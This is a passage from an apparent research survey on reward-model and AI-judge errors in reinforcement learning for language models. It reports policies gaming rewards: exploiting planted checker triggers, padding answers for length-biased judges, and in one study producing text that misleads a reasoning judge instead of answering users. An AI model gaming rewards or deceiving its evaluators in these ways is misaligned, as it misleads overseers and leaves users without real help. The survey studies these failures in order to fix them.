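If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward by a fixed amount by slightly favoring outputs with rare, very large errors. The rarer and larger the errors, the closer the policy's KL divergence from the starting model gets to zero. This holds even for a gain of 1,000 or a million, so no coefficient on the KL penalty is high enough to prevent it. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model is also about as good as the starting model, so the gain in measured reward comes from the reward model's errors.

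The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples, and it would never sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ unless intermediate rewards led it there. Kwa and colleagues also say that the objective doesn't single out these policies, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Limiting the reward would rule out such policies altogether, but the policy would then ignore very large gains and losses, which matter in areas such as stock trading.

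If reward-model errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound. Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that merely average zero at every level of quality aren't enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored accurately. A score above 6 can then come from an exceptional response, which has a chance of about one in a billion, or from a mediocre one with a large error, which is roughly a million times more likely. As the threshold rises, nearly all the selected responses are mediocre, so their expected true reward levels off at no more than 1.

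To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token strings with extreme rewards. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward but require 13 nats of KL divergence, because the string was so improbable.

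That is fairly good evidence against catastrophic errors in those two models. But it covers only small models from 2023 and earlier, and the search could have missed higher scores. The tests also measured the total reward rather than the error, and a light-tailed total only suggests that the error is light-tailed.

If the errors in real reward models are light-tailed, the theory seems to conflict with the falling curves that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, and that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

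### Answers to a slightly different question

A response can also be unfamiliar because it doesn't match its prompt. In ordinary comparison data, both responses answer the same question, so a reward model can often pick the preferred response from its style without relying much on the question. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested for this with pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. For example, one prompt asked for the primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

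One test checks whether a reward model scores the right answer to a question above the answer to a different question. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B did so in 53.6% of cases, averaged over four datasets, against 50% for guessing. People chose the right answer in 82.8% of cases, an estimate based on three of the researchers and 100 examples. In the reverse test, where the answer is fixed and the task is to pick the question it belongs to, the reward models were right 49.4% of the time and people 81.7%. The same reward models picked the better response in 75.6% of ordinary comparisons, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

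Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model on examples in the format of their test. Averaged over the four datasets, this kind of training raised consistency to 64.2% and ordinary accuracy by only about a point, to 76.6%. They trained one policy with the fine-tuned reward model and another with the standard one, both on questions from Stack Exchange, and people rated the policies' answers to 500 new questions.

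| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4's score out of 10, single questions | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| GPT-4's score out of 10, longer conversations | 2.39 | 3.18 |

Usefulness was the only human rating that clearly improved. Each reward model was used to train only one policy, and the fine-tuning changed the reward model's data as well as its consistency. The study therefore supports a link between consistency and useful answers but does not show how strong that link is.

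The 53.6% figure is also from 2023, and there seems to be no published rerun of the test on current reward models. The closest recent evidence concerns process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a policy trained against one of these models lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its responses without changing their meaning. The scores depended heavily on surface form, as did those studied by Shen and colleagues, which changed too little when the meaning changed.

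### Planting errors that a policy can exploit

A learned reward model has many overlapping errors, so it is hard to trace a bad result to one of them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added one error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps. With a fully correct checker, both models went from about 20% to about 90% correct.

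| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips right or wrong verdicts at random | Delay, though OLMo ended lower when half of its right answers failed |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within a set margin of the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
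| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse |

Wrong rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models could then earn rewards for correct answers and improve.

Accepting wrong answers weakened the training signal for improving the models. The false positive rate for nearly correct answers rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. When every response in a group passes, all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

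The same kind of error had different effects depending on which keyword was rewarded. With "Certainly!", the model added the word to the start of its answers and otherwise reasoned much as before. According to Gupta and Joshi, it ended at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Rewarding "python" reinforced a different way of answering, in which the model wrote a program and, because it couldn't run code, made up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

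Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain trigger t

A* is the advantage a response would have with a correct checker. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, a phrase that appears only in the right answers has a C of +1, and one that appears only in the wrong answers has a C of −1. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases that the starting model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses.

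| | Phrase goes with right answers | Phrase goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| More common at the start | Plateau | Collapse |
| Less common at the start | Spreads, then plateau | Fades, with little effect |

The less common phrases that accompanied wrong answers became rarer because the model was also rewarded for right answers, which seldom contained them. A trigger's reliability also affects whether the policy exploits it. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time.

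A low error rate measured before training doesn't rule out a total collapse, because the policy can later learn to produce exactly the wrong answers the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors than the checker that accepted them on both sides, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Their explanation is that errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle, whereas errors on one side teach the model to aim too high or too low. Youden's J, which predicted the direction of learning under random errors, would rank these two checkers in the wrong order.

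A perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse required one on every second step. Even then, in most cases the models kept using the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

Flattery, length and a confident tone resemble the more common triggers, since a supervised model already produces all three. They should do moderate harm if they tend to accompany good answers, and severe harm if they tend to replace them. The harm could be worse in RLHF than in these experiments because a reward model's score usually has no fixed maximum. With a pass/fail reward, a policy that always triggers the error has nothing more to gain from it, but a policy trained on a reward model's score may keep making its answers longer or more flattering long after quality has stopped improving.

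### The kind of error matters more than the rate

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from their 58 studies, which cover more varied errors than the planted ones. The structure of an error largely determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how large the loss is in each case.

In one study, incomplete unit tests for short programs accepted some wrong code. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 steps, so the policy evidently did not learn to produce such code. In another study, by contrast, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit a process reward model that scored whole solutions to grade-school math problems. The policy's accuracy fell from 71% to 31%.

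Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. A policy that never produces outputs that trigger the error can't learn to exploit it, so a reward model that worked well with a weak policy may fail with a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi found that model families also differ. In one study, researchers first trained six models on examples that included a little cheating. Two Qwen models then learned to cheat and collapsed, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others cheated little or not at all.

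The evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The survey also left out most work on reward models trained on human preferences. For RLHF, the evidence that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate therefore comes mainly from the overoptimization experiments, which usually used another model in place of human raters.

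## Rewards given by AI judges instead of people

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges responses in one of two ways. It can compare pairs of responses, and developers then train a reward model on its choices as they would on people's. The judge's mistakes carry over into the reward model, which adds some of its own. Alternatively, the judge can score every response while the policy trains, so no separate reward model is necessary. The policy then trains directly on the judge's scores and can learn to produce the kinds of responses the judge overrates.

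### From Constitutional AI to rubrics

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the first method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles and asked a language model which of two responses better fit one of them. These choices became the labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it put nearly all its probability on one answer, and the trained policy behaved in extreme ways. The researchers therefore limited the probability in each label to between 40% and 60%, which kept the reward gap implied by any label to at most ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. In Elo ratings based on crowdworkers' judgments, the resulting model was less harmful than models trained on human labels alone, at similar helpfulness.

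Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two kinds of feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human raters preferred the trained policies at these rates:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the supervised model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against the supervised model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |

In a separate test, raters also judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the supervised model. Having the AI judge score responses directly, without a reward model, worked at least as well. On summaries, direct scoring beat the supervised model 74% of the time and the reward-model method with a judge of the same size 60% of the time.

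Since 2025, many researchers have combined direct scoring with rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain, which helps in fields such as medicine where no program can check an answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, write the reward as

reward = Σ w_k · z_k / Σ max( w_k , 0 )

Here z_k is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion k and 0 if not, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for the dose and 2 for saying when to see a doctor, and subtracts 4 for recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that gives the right drug and dose but also recommends the dangerous combination scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4.

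The information company Thomson Reuters also used AI judges when it trained a model for legal, tax and news work (Chen, Parker and colleagues, *Thomson*, 2026). The judges supplied about two-thirds of the kinds of reward, including those for drafting, factual support and adherence to a constitution. Programs supplied the rest, for example by checking that a cited source exists.

### Different scores for the same response

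An AI judge may give the same response 8 points on one call and 6 on the next. If the other responses in the group are about equally good, group normalization magnifies this difference into a large advantage.

The Thomson report describes a way to test for this without a training run. The developers collect several responses to each of many prompts and have the judge score each response several times. They then compare how much the scores vary between responses with how much they vary when the judge rescores the same response. Here is an invented example with one prompt and two scores per response.

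| Response | First score | Second score | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The judge's noise variance, σ_judge², is the average of the last column, which is 2. The test also needs σ_single², the variance within a group when each response gets only one score, as it does in training. Averaged over all the ways of picking one of the two scores for each response, this is 2.67. The ratio of signal to noise (SNR) is then

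SNR² = σ_single² / σ_judge² − 1 = 2.67/2 − 1 = 0.33

so the SNR is about 0.58. In other words, the real differences between responses are little more than half as large as the judge's random error. If clearer instructions brought each pair of scores within 1 point of each other and left the means alone, the noise variance would drop to 0.5 and the SNR would rise to about 1.7.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes what such errors do to GRPO. If they are independent and follow a bell curve, a response whose true reward is one standard deviation above the group's average gets a positive advantage with probability

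Φ( SNR · √( G / (G − 1) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and G is the group size. For groups of eight, that gives 73% at an SNR of 0.58 and 96% at 1.7. A judge with an SNR of zero gets the sign right half the time.

Chen, Parker and colleagues found that the SNR was a useful but imperfect predictor of whether a reward would improve during reinforcement learning, and they used it to reject unsuitable judges and instructions. They also warn that a judge with a high SNR can still be wrong. For example, a judge that gave one point per 100 words would be perfectly repeatable. Only a comparison with experts' opinions can reveal that kind of error.

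Asking the judge narrower questions can reduce the noise. A judge giving a single overall score has to weigh several qualities at once, and may weigh them differently on each call. Thomson Reuters used rubrics with four to six criteria, each scored from 1 to 7, and combined the scores with a geometric mean so that high scores could not easily offset a low one. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3.

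Another way to reduce the noise is to score each response several times and average the scores. Averaging four calls halves the noise, which raises an SNR of 0.58 to about 1.15. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which trains a judge and a policy in turn with GRPO, proves that comparing one response's score with the average of several scores for the other recovers the true preference more often than comparing two single scores. If the real difference equals the standard deviation of the noise, a comparison of two single scores is right 76% of the time, and a comparison against an average of four is right 81% of the time. The theorem assumes independent bell-shaped noise, so it does not cover errors that the judge repeats on every call.

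### Judges that give too many ties

A perfectly repeatable judge is of little use if it gives every response the same score, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured this problem using the tie rate, the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs. If six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, 15 pairs are tied, so the tie rate is 54%.

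One study compared AI judges' true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Two small Qwen policies trained on medical and scientific questions with two judges, giving eight settings and 16 test results. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. The benefit depended on the judge, with ratings producing the better policy in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B.

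GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did in all four of its settings. Yet training on ratings usually produced the better policy, probably because ratings distinguished between more responses. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a test of research questions. The researchers graded the final policies with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family as the judge that did best with ratings, so part of the result may come from the two models favoring similar responses.

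Finer scores can also do harm by randomly giving different scores to equally good responses. That probably wasn't the main effect here, since ratings were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings.

The order of the judge's output also mattered. Giving the verdict before the explanation led to the best average result in 12 of 16 cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a mistaken explanation can lead to a wrong verdict.

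### Order, length and wording

The order of two answers can affect which one an AI judge prefers. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. The largest of their three PaLM 2 judges chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. The researchers averaged the two verdicts to remove most of this bias. For example, suppose answer A should win 60% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.4, and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. A then wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 58%, close to the correct 60%.

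Order bias mostly wastes labels, because the policy doesn't control where its answer appears. If developers randomize the order, the bias behaves like random error. Lee and colleagues successfully trained policies on labels averaged over both orders, but their results don't isolate the effect of averaging.

A policy controls the length and wording of its answers, so it can exploit a judge's biases about them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with several judges, using the same rubrics each time. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with answers limited to 4,000 characters. Before training, 4% of its answers reached that limit. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% did, and the trained policy scored 0.208, lower than the untrained model's 0.266. In the main test, which allowed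 much longer answers, the trained policy scored 0.322 and the untrained model 0.257. Training evidently taught the policy something useful, but it also made its answers much longer.

Adding a length penalty during reinforcement learning fixed much of this. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the penalty cut the average answer length from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score under the limit from 0.296 to 0.314.

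Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct test, in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit those less related to the task. An auditing agent without access to the judge identified all six affected runs.

Judges can also contradict themselves. A judge may give answer A a higher score than B when it sees them separately, then choose B when it sees them together. Whether training reinforces A or B then depends on whether the developer uses scores or comparisons. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to avoid this and to ignore order, length and format. They used pairs of judgments in which only these features differed, and rewarded the judge when its scores matched its comparisons. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, but there is no evidence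 yet about the policies it would train.

AI judges with similar scores on standard accuracy measures can still differ in how lenient they are. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 1,248 decisions about citations. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations that are accepted. On whether a source supported a claim, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 and were statistically indistinguishable, yet some judges were much more lenient than others.

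Two judges with the same F1 score can affect training differently. In an invented example, one judge accepts 90 of 100 good citations and 30 of 100 bad ones, while another accepts 72 of the good and 4 of the bad. Both have an F1 of 0.82, but the first would reward 30% of the bad citations that a policy writes, and the second only 4%.

In the same study, a judge's price was a poor predictor of its quality. GPT-5-mini judged the relevance of sources best and cost about one twenty-third as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Leung, Lumer and colleagues did not use any of the judges to train a policy.

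### Errors that judges share

If one judge makes mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several and combine their verdicts. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

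n_eff = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · φ )

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/φ, about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, the nine were worth 1.99.

When all nine AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. More sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the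 panel and nine independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI judges, worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But this comparison favors people, because the majority opinion of the same annotators defined the right answer. A mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

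Averaging judges' scores removes less noise from a reward when the judges' errors are correlated. If the errors are equally large and φ is the correlation between them, averaging k judges leaves φ + (1 − φ)/k of one judge's error variance. For Kohli's nine judges, that is 46%, and adding more judges would not bring it below 39%. If the shared errors depend on something the policy controls, such as a confident tone, the policy can still exploit them.

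Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested panels of two AI judges in reinforcement learning. With a single judge, the policy's HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, depending on which of five judges was used.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
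| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted and disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

The panels beat the better judge only when the researchers gave an advantage of zero to responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. Averaging alone was not enough. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. As the researchers loosened the cutoff for disagreement in small steps on 1,000 prompts, the score went from 0.301 to 0.330 to 0.273. Such jumps suggest that luck in a training run matters about as much as the method. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the panel's lead of 0.412 to 0.406, with five random seeds per policy, was not statistically significant.

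GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, but the best panel still came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded them. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that dropping disputed responses is risky, because one judge may have noticed a real danger that the other missed, and the policy would then learn nothing from it. The method also does not help when both judges make the same mistake, because they agree.

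### Judges that reason, and policies that mislead them

A judge that reasons before it scores should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design much like the overoptimization experiments of 2022. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, was the reference judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores, some directly and some after reasoning. They then trained three policies against each judge with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and used the reference judge to score the results.

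The policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the reference judge prevented the decline.

Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the reference judge. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. When the researchers read the outputs of the best-scoring policy, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was producing text that misled the judge into giving a high score. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected followed the same pattern. The judge's instructions already contained warnings against such outputs, and further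 changes to the instructions did not solve the problem.

The outputs also misled a model that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged by GPT-4.1, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons with a baseline model. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, won 85.2%. Policies that started from Qwen models did worse on this benchmark.

An ordinary accuracy test did not predict which judges the policies would exploit. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics scored 89.7 for agreement with the reference judge (100 would be perfect), but policies exploited it. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9, yet it produced policies that the reference judge scored highly. It succeeded because it had access to the reference judge's own reasoning during training. Reasoning judges trained without that access failed in much the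 same way as non-reasoning ones.

A likely explanation is that a judge trained on the reference judge's reasoning inherits its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit them in one judge also exploits them in the other. This is a problem for any experiment that uses one model's score as the true reward, because a rising score may mean that the policy has learned to exploit that model's weaknesses too.

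Scoring policies with a judge that wasn't used in training is still better than relying on the training judge. In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, training raised the policy's score by 0.265 under the training judge but by only 0.111 under a judge from another model family. Judges may use the same scale differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much of the gain was real. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which ranks the responses in a group by repeatedly comparing them, reports gains that persist under a judge not used in training, but both judges were Qwen models, so this is a weaker check.

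Another remedy is to train the judge on inputs that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi tested this in reinforcement learning, with a judge that accepted or rejected answers to math problems. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on one dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Training the judge further prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets and cut the average number of wrong acceptances per run from 655 to 42. But a new search still found inputs that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, and the test covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

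### Rubrics that ask for the wrong thing

A perfect judge can still train a bad policy if the rubric leaves out something important. Gupta and Joshi summarize a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues that separates this problem from errors by the judge. Measured against a panel of stronger models, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met ones. That gives a Youden's J of about 0.83, high enough for steady learning if the errors were random, but they weren't. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

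A stronger judge showed no such trend. Even so, when other judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to meet the rubric's criteria at the expense of qualities it didn't mention. Those judges were also language models with their own biases, but such a large majority is hard to dismiss.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing a rubric's criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, because the rubric then rewarded the opposite of what it should. Leaving out some of the criteria lowered the score much less, because the rest still rewarded some of the right things.

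Reference answers help developers write better rubrics. In a reinforcement learning test, policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they didn't. Judges also need something to check facts against. Thomson Reuters therefore used its rubrics to grade the quality of an argument and left factual accuracy to separate rewards, which compared each claim with source documents. One of these rewards gave less credit for repeated citations, so that a policy could not raise its score by citing the same source many times.

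### Choosing between AI and human feedback

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. AI labels are also usually more repeatable, and a developer can get thousands overnight from a judge that applies the same instructions to each response.

Repeatability helps most when there are few labels. In an invented example, an AI judge's scores for a confident but mediocre answer have a random error of 0.5 points and are 0.3 points too high on average. People's scores have a random error of 2 points but no such bias. The table shows the typical error in the average score.

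| Number of ratings | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The AI judge is more accurate than people with one or ten ratings but less accurate with a hundred, because its average never gets closer than 0.3 points to the truth. Reinforcement learning resembles the hundred-rating case, since it combines scores from many thousands of responses.

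People also have shared biases. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences, and ChatGPT users' clicks helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. It is therefore plausible that AI feedback did about as well as human feedback in Lee and colleagues' comparison, but their raters judged policies from relatively short training with 2023 models. The comparison does not show that the two would remain equal under the longer optimization that exposed the AI judges' flaws in the 2026 study.

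Many developers use both people and AI judges. In Constitutional AI, people labeled helpfulness and a model labeled harmlessness. At Thomson Reuters, legal and other experts wrote the rubrics, and AI judges applied them. The company could not ask experts to review every change to a judge or its instructions, so it used the repeatability test to discard poor versions. Experts then decided whether the remaining versions measured the right thing.

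## Filtering, discounting and correcting rewards before the update

Better labels, reward models and judges reduce the number of wrong scores, but some always reach the training algorithm. Developers can have the algorithm skip responses whose scores look unreliable, lower uncertain scores, adjust for a known error rate, or limit how far the policy moves.

These remedies can conflict. Random errors mostly slow learning, so the remedy is to train longer or put more weight on the reward, but both changes increase the damage from exploitable errors.

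### Keeping the highest and lowest scores

*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines where in its score range a reward model is unreliable. A language model wrote 10 programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a Python benchmark. The researchers grouped programs with similar reward-model scores and measured the share of each group that worked. Over ten repetitions, this share was consistent for groups with high or low scores but varied much more for groups in the middle.

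Their method, PF-PPO, changes which responses PPO learns from:

1. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model ranks them.
2. The algorithm picks responses at random, with a fixed probability for each rank.
3. PPO trains on those responses as usual and ignores the rest.

The researchers tried three sets of probabilities. Best-of-N always picks the top response. Best-worst picks the top response half the time and the bottom one otherwise. Best-random picks the top response half the time and any of the others otherwise.

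To compare these options before training, they calculated R², the share of the variation in actual quality that a straight-line fit to the reward explains. They averaged over groups of responses with similar rewards, which makes R² higher than it would be for single responses. The table shows R² for the starting policy (a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) and the percentage of problems solved after training.

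| Responses used by PPO | R² | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Best-of-N | 0.454 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Best-random | 0.922 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best-worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

R² correctly predicted that best-of-N would do worst. Best-of-N's rewards are all high, so PPO has few bad responses to learn from. Otherwise, R² is a rough guide. Elsewhere the paper reports an R² of only 0.841 for best-random, below the unfiltered value, although best-random did best on two of the three benchmarks.

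The paper's headline gains are 7.9% on HumanEval and 0.7% on MBPP relative to Magicoder, the best earlier model of this size, and 10.0% on LeetCode Contest relative to the best rival training method. Compared with PPO on all the responses, the gains are 2.7, 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points, or four or five problems on each benchmark.

Some of the rise in R² would occur even if the reward model were equally reliable at every score. If rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and actual quality equaled the reward plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, R² would be 0.68 for all responses, 0.86 for responses at the two extremes, and 0.08 for those with rewards above 0.8. A wide spread is still useful because an error of a given size is less likely to reverse the order of two responses whose rewards are far apart.

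Tests on elementary-school math also suggest that filtering does more than remove errors. With a learned reward model, PF-PPO raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2% on one benchmark and from 92.3% to 95.1% on another. With an exact answer checker, which should leave little noise to filter out, accuracy still rose from 82.1% to 83.8% and from 90.8% to 91.2%. The baseline was PPO with one response per prompt, so sampling several responses may explain part of these gains. In a test on eight kinds of task, the change ranged from −0.2 points on code to +2.3 on logic.

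PF-PPO samples more responses than it trains on, but Zhang and colleagues kept the total compute per iteration no higher than that of ordinary PPO. The greater risk is that the policy will exploit errors in the reward model. Overrated responses collect at the top of the ranking, and the filter selects responses from there because their scores are expected to be reliable. If the reward model overrates long, confident answers, PF-PPO will train on them more often than ordinary PPO does.

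A softer version of filtering keeps every response but gives less weight to those with moderate scores. Weighting by the cube of the score's absolute value worked about as well as filtering, with 81.9% on HumanEval and 76.5% on MBPP. The choice between weighting and filtering can matter more when the reliability information is poor. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained on their own majority answers with help from a checker, although only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Using the checker to weight votes improved on plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using it to discard votes made results worse.

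Filtering is easier to justify when a developer knows why a score is uninformative. For example, a response that hits the length limit may fail only because it was cut off before its final answer. Leaving such responses out of the update helped when the limit was short, but not when it was long.

### Lowering scores that reward models disagree on

A second approach keeps every response but reduces its reward when the score is uncertain. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how much they disagree. The penalized reward is

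r_penalized = mean( r_1 … r_k ) − λ · variance( r_1 … r_k )

Here k is the number of reward models and λ sets the size of the penalty. This method is called uncertainty-weighted optimization. A simpler rule, worst-case optimization, uses the lowest of the k scores. The invented example below has three reward models and a λ of 0.5.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Penalized reward | Lowest score |
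|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, familiar | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| B: strange, overrated by one model | 0.3, 1.2, 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.3 |
| C: padded, overrated by all three | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 |

The mean ranks B above A, and both cautious rules reverse that order. Neither rule corrects the error on C, because the three models make the same mistake and so don't disagree.

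Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a gold reward model in place of the true reward. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but using the mean did when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. They matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of that penalty.

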